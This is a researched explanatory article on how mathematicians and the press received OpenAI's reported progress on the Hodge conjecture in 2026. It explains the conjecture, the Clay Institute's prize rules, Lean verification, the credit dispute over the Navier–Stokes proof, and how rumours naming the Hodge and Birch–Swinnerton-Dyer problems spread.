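# How mathematicians and the press received OpenAI's reported progress on the Hodge conjecture

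## The Hodge conjecture and what would count as solving it

In September 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, said it had made "substantial progress" on a second Millennium Prize Problem, one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. It did not name the problem. A post on the social network X named the Hodge conjecture, and 凤凰网's *突发！OpenAI又拿下一个千禧年难题* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, relayed the post on 11 September. Palazzolo's *OpenAI Is Close To Solving Another Millennium Prize Math Problem*, a newsletter of the technology publication The Information, later named the same conjecture, citing one source.

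The difference matters because OpenAI can answer only for its own statement, which could describe several problems and several kinds of result. Some coverage immediately missed this distinction. The summary of *OpenAI杀疯了！五天内再破千禧年数学难题，霍奇猜想也要被攻破了？*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, says OpenAI confirmed progress on the Hodge conjecture itself. The article's text says the company confirmed progress only on "another" Millennium problem, and that the name comes from unattributed reports.

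### The statement

The Hodge conjecture belongs to algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations. William Hodge, a British mathematician, presented it at the International Congress of Mathematicians in 1950. It concerns smooth projective complex varieties. Such a variety X is the set of solutions of a system of polynomial equations in complex projective space, which is ordinary space with complex coordinates and some extra points at infinity. "Smooth" means that X has no corners, cusps or self-crossings. Each complex coordinate consists of two real ones, so a variety of complex dimension n has real dimension 2n. A complex "curve", for example, is a two-dimensional surface.

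Cohomology counts the holes in a space, dimension by dimension. For each whole number k, it assigns to X a vector space H^k(X,Q) over the rational numbers, whose dimension is the number of independent k-dimensional holes. The surface of a doughnut has two independent loops that cannot shrink to a point, so its H¹ has dimension 2. A sphere has no such loop, so its H¹ has dimension 0. Stretching or bending a space does not change these dimensions.

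A subvariety Z of X is a part of X defined by further polynomial equations. If its complex dimension is p less than that of X, it has codimension p and determines a class in H^{2p}(X,Q). This class records how many times Z crosses each closed 2p-dimensional piece of X. An algebraic class is a linear combination of such classes with rational coefficients.

Complex coordinates give the cohomology of X a finer structure. Differential forms are the objects one integrates over a piece of X. Near any point, they are sums of products of the symbols dz and dz̄, with one pair for each complex coordinate z. A form whose terms each have p factors dz and q factors dz̄ has type (p,q). Hodge proved that every cohomology class with complex coefficients splits uniquely into parts of pure type. The classes of type (p,q) form the space H^{p,q}(X).

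The class of a subvariety Z of codimension p always lies in H^{p,p}(X). If X has dimension n, Z has only n−p complex coordinates, so any form with more than n−p factors dz, or more than n−p factors dz̄, vanishes on it. Only a form with exactly n−p of each can have a non-zero integral over Z, which is why the class of Z has type (p,p).

A Hodge class is a rational class of type (p,p), meaning an element of H^{2p}(X,Q) ∩ H^{p,p}(X). Every algebraic class is a Hodge class. The Hodge conjecture is the converse, that for every smooth projective complex variety X and every p, every Hodge class is algebraic. Rationality comes from the topology of X and type comes from its complex coordinates, so there is no obvious reason for a class to satisfy both conditions unless it comes from subvarieties.

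### A worked example

The smallest interesting case involves an elliptic curve E, a curve with an equation such as y² = x³ − x, plus one point at infinity. It has the shape of a doughnut's surface. One can build it from the complex plane by fixing a non-real number τ and gluing together any two points that differ by a whole-number combination of 1 and τ.

The product E×E, whose points are pairs of points of E, has complex dimension 2. Its H¹ has dimension 4, with two loops from each factor, and its H² has dimension 6, one for each pair of those loops. If z₁ and z₂ are the coordinates on the two factors, then dz₁∧dz₂ has type (2,0), dz̄₁∧dz̄₂ has type (0,2), and the four products of one dz with one dz̄ have type (1,1). The Hodge numbers of H² are therefore 1, 4 and 1.

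The Hodge classes are the rational classes inside the four-dimensional middle part, and how many there are depends on τ. Write z₁ = x₁ + τy₁ and z₂ = x₂ + τy₂ with real x and y. A rational class is then a combination

a·dx₁∧dy₁ + b·dx₂∧dy₂ + c·dx₁∧dx₂ + d·dx₁∧dy₂ + e·dy₁∧dx₂ + f·dy₁∧dy₂

with rational coefficients. It has type (1,1) exactly when its product with dz₁∧dz₂ is zero, and multiplying out turns that condition into

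cτ² − (d+e)τ + f = 0.

The coefficients a and b are free. Most values of τ satisfy no quadratic equation with rational coefficients, so c and f must be zero and e must equal −d. That leaves a, b and d, so the Hodge classes have rank 3. The classes of three curves span them: E×{point}, {point}×E, and the diagonal, the set of pairs (x,x).

For some τ the quadratic does have a non-zero rational solution. Take τ = i, where τ² + 1 = 0. Multiplication by i then sends points that are glued together to points that are also glued together, so it is an extra symmetry of E, and E has complex multiplication. The Hodge classes now have rank 4. The missing curve is the graph of the new symmetry, the set of pairs (x, ix). Its class has a = b = c = f = 1 and d = e = 0, which solves the equation. As τ varies, the topology of E×E stays the same, but new Hodge classes and new curves appear at exactly the same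 special values.

### What mathematicians already know

For p = 1, every Hodge class comes from a combination of subvarieties. Solomon Lefschetz proved this long before Hodge's lecture, even with whole-number coefficients. In modern terms, a whole-number class in H² comes from a line bundle (a family of complex lines, one over each point of X) if its (0,2) part is zero, as it is for a Hodge class. On a projective variety, every line bundle has a section that behaves like a ratio of polynomials. The section's zeros minus its poles form a combination of subvarieties with the original class.

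Repeated intersection with a hyperplane extends the result from H² to p = n−1, which settles the conjecture for every variety of dimension up to three. The first open cases are classes of type (2,2) on varieties of dimension four. A Hodge class of this type does not come with an object, like the line bundle for H², whose zeros one could take. The open cases include classes that can be built from any variety X. The diagonal in X×X has a class that splits into pieces according to how much of its degree comes from each factor. All the pieces are Hodge classes, but nobody knows whether they are algebraic in general.

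Two close variants of the conjecture are false. Hodge had not realised that his conjecture could hold only with rational coefficients, and Michael Atiyah and Friedrich Hirzebruch later showed that it fails with whole-number coefficients. The conjecture also fails if X is merely a Kähler manifold, a complex space whose metric gives the splitting into types but which need not be defined by polynomial equations. Steven Zucker found counterexamples among complex tori. A proof must therefore use the polynomial equations in an essential way and allow rational coefficients.

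### Weil classes

The best-known doubts about the conjecture arose from abelian varieties, which are projective varieties whose points form a group. Elliptic curves are the one-dimensional case, and the product E×E of an elliptic curve E with itself is a two-dimensional example. An abelian variety has complex multiplication (CM) when it has as many extra symmetries as its dimension allows.

Cao's *André Weil and the Hodge Conjecture* recounts how the doubts began. The conjecture holds for a variety if every Hodge class on it is a combination of products of classes in H², because one can then intersect the codimension-one subvarieties that Lefschetz's theorem provides. David Mumford and John Tate pursued this simple strategy in the 1960s, but Mumford then found a CM abelian fourfold with Hodge classes of type (2,2) that are not combinations of such products.

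This example ruled out one way of proving the conjecture without refuting the conjecture itself, and it left classes for which nobody could identify a subvariety. When Tate told André Weil about it in 1965, Weil saw that it belonged to a four-dimensional family and that the extra classes came from a single symmetry.

His construction in dimension four starts with an abelian fourfold on which multiplication by i acts by multiplying the coordinates z₁ and z₂ by i, and z₃ and z₄ by −i. Conjugation turns −i into i, so the forms dz₁, dz₂, dz̄₃ and dz̄₄ are all multiplied by i. Their product, dz₁∧dz₂∧dz̄₃∧dz̄₄, has two factors dz and two factors dz̄, so it has type (2,2). The product and its complex conjugate span a two-dimensional space, and because the symmetry determines this space, it has a basis of rational classes, called Weil classes. The same construction gives classes of type (n,n) in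 any even dimension 2n, and with other imaginary quadratic numbers in place of i, provided that the symmetry divides the complex directions into two equal halves. On a surface, Lefschetz's theorem shows that these classes come from curves, but the theorem doesn't apply to them in dimension four and above.

Weil was troubled that the argument produces a Hodge class from symmetry and linear algebra alone, without using any subvariety. He told Tate that, since Tate and Mumford seemed to believe the conjecture, finding the cycles was their job: "I shall rather attempt to show that there is no such cycle." He did not succeed, and later wrote that he knew of no reason at all to believe the conjecture and that a counterexample would be a service to geometers. Cao also reports a remark by the number theorist James Milne that abelian varieties ought to have been one of the easier cases. Cao thinks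 the long failure to settle Weil classes there did much to weaken confidence in the conjecture.

Some of the evidence for the conjecture started from Weil's own ideas. Benedict Gross, then still looking for a thesis topic, heard Weil discuss how one might attack the conjecture and adapted the ideas to a different problem. When he explained the result to Pierre Deligne, Deligne asked whether Gross had proved the Hodge conjecture. Within weeks Deligne had a three-page manuscript, which grew into a theorem that all Hodge classes on abelian varieties are "absolutely Hodge". Roughly, this means that applying any symmetry of the complex number system to the coefficients of the equations of X takes each Hodge class to a Hodge class. Algebraic classes automatically have this property, because the same symmetry can be applied to the equations of the subvarieties. A Weil class without the property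 would have been a counterexample to the conjecture, but Deligne's theorem shows that every Weil class has it.

Fewer of Weil's candidate counterexamples now remain. Eyal Markman proved in 2025 that Weil classes on abelian fourfolds are algebraic, and the manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026 include a proof of the conjecture for CM abelian varieties. Cao, however, wrote the essay because of a September rumour that OpenAI had a counterexample.

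### Proof, counterexample and special case

"Progress" on the conjecture could mean three quite different things.

A proof would have to cover every smooth projective complex variety and every p. It could show that the subvarieties exist without constructing them.

A counterexample needs only one variety with one Hodge class that is not a rational combination of classes of subvarieties. Weil classes are attractive candidates because the symmetry guarantees that they are Hodge classes. In general, even showing that a class is a Hodge class can be hard. When a variety varies in a family, no known algorithm decides whether a given class becomes a Hodge class somewhere in the family.

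Showing that the class is not algebraic is harder still. The possible subvarieties fall into infinitely many families, of ever higher degree, so a finite search can't cover them all. 凤凰网 correctly told its readers that one valid counterexample would be enough to refute the conjecture, but its claim that AI could attack this gap with brute computing power is doubtful. A search can prove that a class is algebraic by finding the right subvarieties, but failing to find them doesn't prove that the class is not algebraic. A counterexample requires an obstruction, a property that all algebraic classes share and that the chosen Hodge class lacks, and on abelian varieties Deligne's theorem has already ruled out the most natural one.

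A special case is a proof for some varieties or some values of p, such as Lefschetz's theorem or the result for CM abelian varieties. It can be very hard to prove and still leave open whether the full conjecture is true, though it does rule out some places to look for a counterexample. Mathematicians would call any of the three "substantial progress", so the phrase alone could describe either a refutation of the conjecture or new support for it.

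### The Clay Institute's conditions

The institute is less flexible about what it rewards. Its offer has covered refutations from the beginning: Arthur Jaffe, then its president, announced it in Paris on 24 May 2000 as money for a proof or a counterexample. The current rules date from September 2018. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), the institute may award a prize only if

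- a qualifying outlet, normally a refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute, has published the solution;
- at least two years have passed since then;
- the solution has won general acceptance among mathematicians worldwide;
- it answers the questions in the official description of the problem.

Only a complete solution to the official problem is eligible for the prize. A proof of a closely related result, such as a special case of the Hodge conjecture, does not qualify, however deep it is.

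The prize rules treat counterexamples differently depending on the problem. For P versus NP and Navier–Stokes, an answer in either direction goes through the standard evaluation. For the other problems, including Hodge, the institute evaluates a proposed counterexample by the same procedure but then decides whether it effectively resolves the problem. If it does, it can win the full prize. If the problem survives once someone reformulates it or removes a special case, the author may receive only a small award from separate funds. This distinction is relevant to the Hodge conjecture because a counterexample has already forced one reformulation. Atiyah and Hirzebruch disproved the version with whole-number coefficients, but the version with rational coefficients remained open.

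The institute's procedure is deliberately slow. The institute does not accept solutions sent directly by their authors, and it ignores supplementary material from them. Once a solution has been published for two years and is generally accepted, the institute decides whether it deserves detailed study and, if so, appoints a committee of at least three people, including two experts in the field. It also considers whether the solution depends crucially on earlier published insights, and it may include the people behind them in the award. Even if a journal had published a complete solution on the day of OpenAI's statement, the institute could not have awarded the prize before September 2028. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company put its later results, from October, in a repository on the code-hosting site GitHub rather than in a journal. The institute can relax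 its rules on where a solution must appear, but only after experts it chooses have advised that a published solution is likely to be correct.

### What Lean checks

OpenAI's GitHub repository also holds proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs. As TechSpot explained when OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, Lean checks that every logical step follows from the system's rules, but not whether a result is important. Anyone can run the check. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* described this as the most important part of the release, because readers no longer had to take the company's word for the mathematics.

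A successful check establishes that the theorem in the file follows from the file's definitions and axioms. Human readers have to judge whether that theorem is the one people care about. This issue arose within days over the Navier–Stokes problem. Scientific American judged the Clay problem solved "as written", but the proof relies on an outside force acting on the fluid. The official wording permits such a force, though many experts leave it out when they think of the problem.

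The Hodge conjecture offers more opportunities for such a mismatch because its statement depends on so many definitions, including those of projective variety, rational cohomology, Hodge type and the class of a subvariety. If a file said "integer" instead of "rational", or allowed all Kähler manifolds, Lean would accept a valid refutation of that statement, but the result would not be new, because both versions are already known to be false. Someone who knows the subject has to read the definitions, which takes much less time than reading the proof.

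The Clay Mathematics Institute wants more than correctness. In September, its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the evaluation process as "deliberately unhurried". By 4 December, the institute had a formally verified proof of the Riemann Hypothesis to respond to. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) acknowledges that the rules date from a time when formal verification was far less developed, but keeps their principles. These include both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding", and the institute expects that getting from the verified proof to "the required state of rigorous human understanding" will be arduous.

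## The Navier–Stokes announcement of 8 September and the dispute over credit

About two days after publishing a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, OpenAI made a statement about a second Millennium Prize Problem. When that statement and the reports about the Hodge conjecture came out, mathematicians were already arguing about why the company had taken up Navier–Stokes and how it had treated two people who were working on something close to it.

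### The result

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For a fluid with velocity u, pressure p and viscosity ν, under an outside force f, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u − νΔu + ∇p = f, with ∇·u = 0.

The second equation means that the fluid is incompressible. Viscosity evens out differences in speed between neighbouring parts of the fluid. The problem is whether this always stops the speed from growing without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call blow-up. Proving any one of the four statements in the official description settles the problem. Statement A is that, without an outside force, a smooth flow in infinite space stays smooth forever. Statement B is the same claim for space that repeats periodically. Statements C and D are that, in the same two settings, some smooth starting flow and smooth force lead to a breakdown.

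OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, a paper of about 165 pages published on 8 September, proves C and D. The fluid starts at rest, a smooth force stirs it, and a vortex forms that spirals inward and collapses to a point. If τ is the time left before the collapse, the vortex's core has a radius of order τ^(1/2) and a height of order τ^(1/2−h), where h is a fixed number below 1/100. The fluid there moves at a speed of order τ^(−1/2−h). Multiplying the volume by the square of the speed gives a kinetic energy of order τ^(1/2−3h), which shrinks to zero as the collapse approaches, so the speed can become infinite without infinite energy.

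The hard part is keeping the force smooth. Any incompressible flow satisfies the equations if f is defined as the left-hand side, but for the vortex by itself that f also becomes infinite, in a ring around the core. The proof removes the infinite part by adding rapid oscillations, called pulses, to the flow in the ring. The pulses draw energy from the vortex, grow, and then die away under viscosity. While they last, they carry momentum in the pattern that sustains the vortex. After a long series of smaller corrections, the remaining force is smooth even at blow-up.

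### The agents and the dates

News reports disagree about when the agents started work. Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem*, gives 28 August, while Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) gives 1 September. In OpenAI's own account, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), 28 August is when the company began training the model, and 1 September is when it launched the agents, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems. The agents found the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the launch. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable OpenAI model, then took another 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version.

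About 10,000 agents worked at once in the group that found the proof. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, put the computing cost at several million dollars.

The post also has some bearing on the later Hodge rumour, because OpenAI first set its agents on every open Millennium Prize Problem, including the Hodge conjecture, from 1 September. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). The agents also received some easier problems. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents proved blow-up, with no outside force, for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution to build on.

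The agents produced roughly 300 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a language model generates one at a time) across all the problems, including about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI did not say how the other 170 billion were divided, and its post reported no result on the Hodge conjecture. Readers who heard two days later about "substantial progress" on another Millennium problem could reasonably guess that some of this other work had succeeded, but could not tell on which problem.

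### What Buckmaster and Alpöge had done

The rumour that set OpenAI to work concerned two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of OpenAI's rival Anthropic. They were building on a method developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain. The method, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains, combines infinitely many layers of flow, none of which blows up by itself. By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had used it to produce a blow-up in a version of the Euler equations. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the sum of infinitely many smooth forces can be rough. The total force in their construction was rough, while the official Navier–Stokes problem requires a smooth one.

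Buckmaster and Alpöge set out to make the force smooth, with a great deal of help from AI models, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. According to Live Science, they had a proof for the Euler equations on 15 August. They had verified it in Lean by 22 August. But Buckmaster called the first version the most horrendous proof he had ever read, and they wanted time to rewrite it.

By 3 September, Buckmaster had heard through Alpöge that news of their progress had reached OpenAI. He wrote to a mathematician at the company that day, without saying which problem they had solved. On 6 September, OpenAI told him that its model had proved blow-up for the forced Navier–Stokes equations. "When I heard 'forced,'" he wrote, "it was a bright red flag," because almost nobody else he knew of was taking that approach.

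Late on 7 September, about twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, the pair released proofs of blow-up with a smooth force for the three-dimensional Euler equations, the Boussinesq equations for buoyant fluids, and the equations for a fluid in a porous medium. Terence Tao (2026), a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, called the work "a remarkable achievement" and regretted that the pair had to release it far earlier than planned. Buckmaster apologised for the presentation and described one of the papers as "AI slop". None of the three results solves the Navier–Stokes problem. The pair said they also had a proof for an easier version of that problem but had not finished verifying it.

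In a statement published with the papers, Buckmaster said he had asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on, or had access to, the Codex sessions that held all the pair's drafts. He said he was told that the model did not look up user data, and that he got no answer when he asked again about training. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported this as an allegation that OpenAI had adopted the pair's method. Buckmaster was more careful, saying that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and "I am not accusing anyone of anything."

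OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. The next evening, the company told the New York Times that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts of the previous two months to have influenced the system, including through training, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*.

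Later coverage tended to conflate three complaints: that OpenAI had taken the idea from Buckmaster and Alpöge, that it had not credited people properly, and that nobody had checked its proof. Each needs a different kind of evidence, and one can be justified without the others.

### Where the idea came from

Buckmaster's strongest point comes from OpenAI's own post, in which the company acknowledges that it started work on the problem because of a rumour that turned out to be about him and Alpöge. Their work therefore helped determine when OpenAI tried the problem, even if nobody at the company saw any of it.

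It is less clear whether this determined how OpenAI approached the problem. OpenAI says it believed the pair had solved Navier–Stokes, and learned only after finishing its own proof that they had solved the forced Euler problem. The word "forced" also has an innocent explanation, because OpenAI gave the four official statements of the problem, A, B, C and D, to separate groups of agents. C and D allow a force, so the agents would have tried forced versions without a tip from anyone.

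OpenAI's strongest point is that its proof uses different mathematics. Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren, mathematicians at Fudan University in Shanghai, worked through the proof to write a readable account of it. In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*, Lei and Ren (2026) contrast it with the constructions of Alpöge and Buckmaster, in which ever finer layers of oscillation grow out of the flow already built. Tao had pointed out that in the method behind those constructions, the fine oscillations barely affect the larger flow. OpenAI's proof depends on that effect, because the momentum carried by the pulses keeps the force smooth as the vortex blows up.

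Scientific American had reported on 8 September that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's, and Quanta Magazine that both teams relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The comparison is fair for the general plan, since both teams looked for a blow-up under a smooth force and let a large flow amplify small oscillations, but it doesn't hold for the main mechanism. The Euler results also differ, because OpenAI's needs no force.

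So OpenAI's agents are unlikely to have copied the pair's proof. The difference between the proofs doesn't rule out a subtler influence through training, however, and OpenAI's second denial is narrower than it sounds. It mentions Buckmaster's prompts but not Alpöge's, and it covers only two months of a collaboration that had lasted most of a year, although those months include the August breakthrough. Only OpenAI has the records that could settle the question.

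### Who deserves credit

The dispute is about how OpenAI proposed to share the credit, and about the people who pioneered the approach. There is little disagreement about the theorems. OpenAI recognises the pair's priority on the forced Euler equations, and the pair do not claim to have solved Navier–Stokes first.

Buckmaster says OpenAI made him two offers, according to Engadget's *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?* Under the first, he and Alpöge would publish their Euler result and OpenAI would publish Navier–Stokes the next day. Under the second, Buckmaster would write the Navier–Stokes paper without Alpöge and credit OpenAI's model. He declined both. OpenAI says that in the same discussions it offered a joint announcement recognising the pair's priority, with access to its prompts and later to the proof. Both accounts may be accurate but incomplete. If OpenAI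 did propose leaving out Alpöge because he works for a competitor, as Buckmaster says, that would be hard to defend by the normal standards of mathematics.

Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa have a separate claim to credit. Charles Fefferman of Princeton University, who wrote the official description of the problem, called them the heroes of the story. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper has a section on earlier work and sixteen references, but it cites neither man. OpenAI's separate paper on the Euler equations does cite them. If Lei and Ren's comparison is right, the Navier–Stokes proof does not depend on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method. The omission is still odd in a paper about blow-up under a force, and Lei and Ren include the two men in their own survey of related constructions.

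Tao raised a different worry, which would apply even if OpenAI's account were entirely correct. He wrote that the mere rumour of someone working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to "flatten it" before the original project has matured (quoted in Willison, 2026). This gives mathematicians a reason to keep promising ideas to themselves. Within days of the announcement, 25 Fields Medal winners had signed a declaration criticising AI companies' approach to mathematics more broadly.

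No settlement of the credit dispute appears to have become public by early December 2026.

### Whether anyone had checked the proof

OpenAI first described its result on a call with reporters. The Next Web objected that OpenAI had not published the proof, whereas Buckmaster and Alpöge had posted Lean files that anyone could check. This complaint was justified for a few hours, until OpenAI released the paper and its own Lean files later that day.

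OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* describes its files as proving statements C and D for every positive viscosity, and blow-up for the unforced Euler equations. It also points to instructions for checking the proofs independently with a program called Comparator. Of the three complaints, Lean can resolve only the one about whether the proofs are correct. The day after the announcement, Olga Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley and the Technical University of Berlin, wrote in a post that Lean verification "cannot, by itself, settle scientific credit" or show that the process of discovery was fair (quoted in Torres 2026, *No. 025*).

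Mathematicians took longer to understand the proof, but by the end of November their understanding was well advanced. Lei and Ren first wrote a two-part exposition, for which they claim no original mathematical contribution, and then shortened the argument, which required understanding how it worked. *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 2026), dated 27 November, gives a self-contained proof that builds the background vortex in finitely many steps and replaces the repeated pulse corrections with a single fixed-point argument. The Clay Institute has not given a verdict, and its two-year waiting period would not yet allow one. OpenAI has said that it does not intend to claim the prize.

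One remaining objection was that the proof relied on an outside force acting on the fluid. In September Scientific American had reported that it was unclear whether anyone could extend the proof to a fluid without one. On 20 November, Tao (2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge and Buckmaster had obtained a blow-up for the unforced Navier–Stokes equations, again with heavy use of AI. Their solution starts from smooth data and repeats the same pattern at smaller and smaller scales as the blow-up approaches.

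## OpenAI's statement about a second, unnamed problem

On 10 September, two days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, the New York Times ran a feature in which OpenAI said it had made "substantial progress" on another Millennium Prize Problem. According to an article on 凤凰网, the company told the newspaper that it had made the progress in the previous five days and was considering how to publish the results prudently. That article attributes the statement to OpenAI without naming a speaker.

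OpenAI did not say which problem it meant. Besides Navier–Stokes, five Millennium Prize Problems were still open: the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, P versus NP, the Riemann hypothesis, and the Yang–Mills problem from quantum physics. The company had put its agents to work on all of them on 1 September, so its earlier account did not rule any out. It also did not say whether it had a proof, a counterexample or a special case, and it offered no paper, Lean file or date.

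Counted back from 10 September, the five days began on 5 September, the day the agents finished the Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI had moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes during that effort, so the timing suggests that it sent agents back to at least one of them afterwards. Outside experts had also had almost no time to examine whatever the agents produced.

OpenAI had also used the phrase "substantial progress" two days before its statement to the New York Times. In The Pioneer's report on Navier–Stokes, the company gives its goal as reporting on "the substantial progress of our AI", referring to how capable its models are. The statement to the Times used the phrase for work on a single mathematical problem.

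On 8 September OpenAI had released a written proof and a Lean version, and said it was important "to inform the world about the pace of AI progress". That aim may explain why the company mentioned the second problem before it was ready to publish. But the statement gave mathematicians nothing to check, so people working on any of the five problems knew only that OpenAI might have overtaken them.

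### How the Hodge conjecture became attached to the statement

The name came from X, where people were sharing it before the statement appeared. The Pakistani newspaper The News International published *AI rumors spark frenzy over two Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) online at 7:34 a.m. New York time on 10 September. A second article on 凤凰网 dates the New York Times feature to the early hours of 11 September in Beijing, which is noon on 10 September in New York at the earliest. The rumour was therefore published more than four hours before the statement.

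The News International quotes a post that begins, "I am told the Hodge Conjecture is very close to being verified by OpenAI". The post's author then warned that this might not be true, given how many rumours were circulating. The newspaper does not name the author, and "I am told" suggests that the author heard the claim from someone else, so it is unclear who started the rumour.

The wording was also ambiguous, because to "verify" a conjecture can mean to prove it or to check a finished argument about it, which might be a refutation. The News International paraphrased the post as saying that OpenAI was nearing a proof, and one of the X users it quoted imagined a general theory of why all Hodge classes are algebraic. By contrast, 凤凰网's second article said that past research mostly pointed towards the conjecture being false, although further down it described mathematicians as deeply divided.

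The Hodge conjecture may have entered the rumours even earlier, in connection with Anthropic. Another X user in The News International's article recalled the original Navier–Stokes rumour as "Ant [Anthropic] did it, plus Hodge". This fits an account from 6 September in *韦神主攻的千禧年难题，被Claude攻破了？* (2026) by 新智元, a Chinese outlet that covers AI. The technology blogger Andrew Curran had posted a "prediction" on X that Claude had solved Navier–Stokes and that Anthropic would announce it before its stock market flotation. The mathematician Elliot Glazer traced the rumours and found that the first version had Anthropic solving two Millennium problems, which someone later corrected to one. Another account on X claimed "several".

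OpenAI says it heard on 1 September that two of the problems had been resolved, so it had probably heard that first version. The part about Navier–Stokes was a garbled report of Buckmaster and Alpöge's work on the Euler equations. If the X user remembered correctly, the other part was about the Hodge conjecture, and the correction had removed it. By 10 September, reports about the Hodge conjecture were circulating again, this time about OpenAI instead of Anthropic.

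The post's author may have had a good source, since the post credited OpenAI with a result on a second Millennium problem before the company had said anything publicly about one. But such a result was not hard to guess, because OpenAI had announced on 8 September that it had tried every open problem, and after Navier–Stokes many people expected another success. Alternatively, the author, or whoever told the author, may have reused a name from the earlier rumour.

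OpenAI's statement made the first explanation somewhat more likely because it confirmed half of the post. It did not confirm the other half, which named the problem. The statement could have referred to any of five problems, so it did not prove the whole rumour.

### The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer rumour

The same post contained a second rumour, that "one of OpenAI or Anthropic" was close to solving the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture. This conjecture is about the rational points on elliptic curves with rational coefficients, meaning the points whose coordinates are both rational. For example, (12, 36) is a rational point on the curve y² = x³ − 36x. A line through two rational points meets the curve in a third, and repeating this step produces more. The rank r of the curve is the number of independent points needed to produce all the others, apart from a finite number of exceptions. A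 curve has infinitely many rational points exactly when r is at least 1.

Nobody has a method that is certain to find the rank of every curve. In the 1960s Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer used EDSAC-2, an early computer in Cambridge, to look for the rank indirectly. For each prime p, let N_p be the number of solutions of the curve's equation modulo p, including the point at infinity. N_p is always fairly close to p, but it tends to be slightly larger for a curve with many rational points. The calculations suggested that the product of N_p/p over all primes up to x grows roughly like (log x)^r, where r is the rank.

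The modern statement uses a function L(E,s) that combines the counts for all primes. At s = 1 it behaves roughly like the product of the ratios p/N_p. If the product of N_p/p grows without limit, L(E,1) should therefore be zero. The conjecture is that the order of this zero equals r.

A proof would also settle the congruent number problem, an ancient question mentioned by 凤凰网 that asks which whole numbers are areas of right-angled triangles with rational sides. For example, 6 is the area of the triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5. A whole number n is such an area exactly when the curve y² = x³ − n²x has rank at least 1.

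One of the sceptics in The News International asked, "What would close even mean for BSD?", using the conjecture's usual abbreviation. Work by Benedict Gross, Don Zagier and Victor Kolyvagin in the 1980s led to a proof that the rank equals the order of the zero when that order is 0 or 1. For higher orders, mathematicians had no general way to construct the points that the conjecture predicts, so it was unclear what an almost finished proof would look like. The sceptic also asked why an insider would say that one of two laboratories was close without saying which. Someone with direct knowledge would normally know which one it was, so the story had probably passed through several people.

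Anthropic did have a result about elliptic curves that month. On 16 September, Bischoff reported in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that Claude had taken days to beat a record that mathematicians had spent years pursuing. Such searches usually look for curves of high rank. Mathematicians can show that a curve has at least a certain rank by finding enough independent points on it, without proving anything about L(E,s), so the record is not a step towards proving the conjecture. The rumour could have grown out of talk about this work, but that is a guess.

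No proof of the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture from either company appears to have become public by early December. Press coverage gives some indirect support for this. When Associated Press (2026) reported on 21 November that an Anthropic mathematician claimed to have solved a famous problem, it counted only one earlier claim of this kind in recent months from an AI company or its associates. That was presumably the Navier–Stokes claim, so there was probably no separate announcement about Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer in between. The rumour seems to have faded without anyone confirming or retracting it.

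### Two articles from 11 September

The two articles on 凤凰网 show how the statement and the rumours merged within a day. The site republished both from Chinese outlets that cover AI, the first at 1:17 a.m. Beijing time on 11 September and the second at 7:45 a.m.

The overnight article, which also ran on 华尔街见闻, opens with a fair paraphrase of OpenAI's statement, including the five days and the fact that publication was undecided. The next sentence, which cites no source, reads in translation, "The latest news shows that the problem in question is the Hodge conjecture." A reader would naturally take this as another detail from OpenAI's announcement, but it comes from the kind of post that The News International had called just a rumour the day before.

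In its overnight text, 凤凰网 also links the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer rumour only to Anthropic, although the post on X had said it could be either company. It repeats the post's conditional prediction that three Millennium problems might be solved within a month, but omits the warning that the rumour might be false. In the headline, it goes further, announcing that OpenAI has solved another Millennium problem within five days and asking whether the Hodge conjecture is about to be solved too. It also gives the codename of OpenAI's new model as "Aeon" in one heading, but describes the name as outside speculation in the paragraph below.

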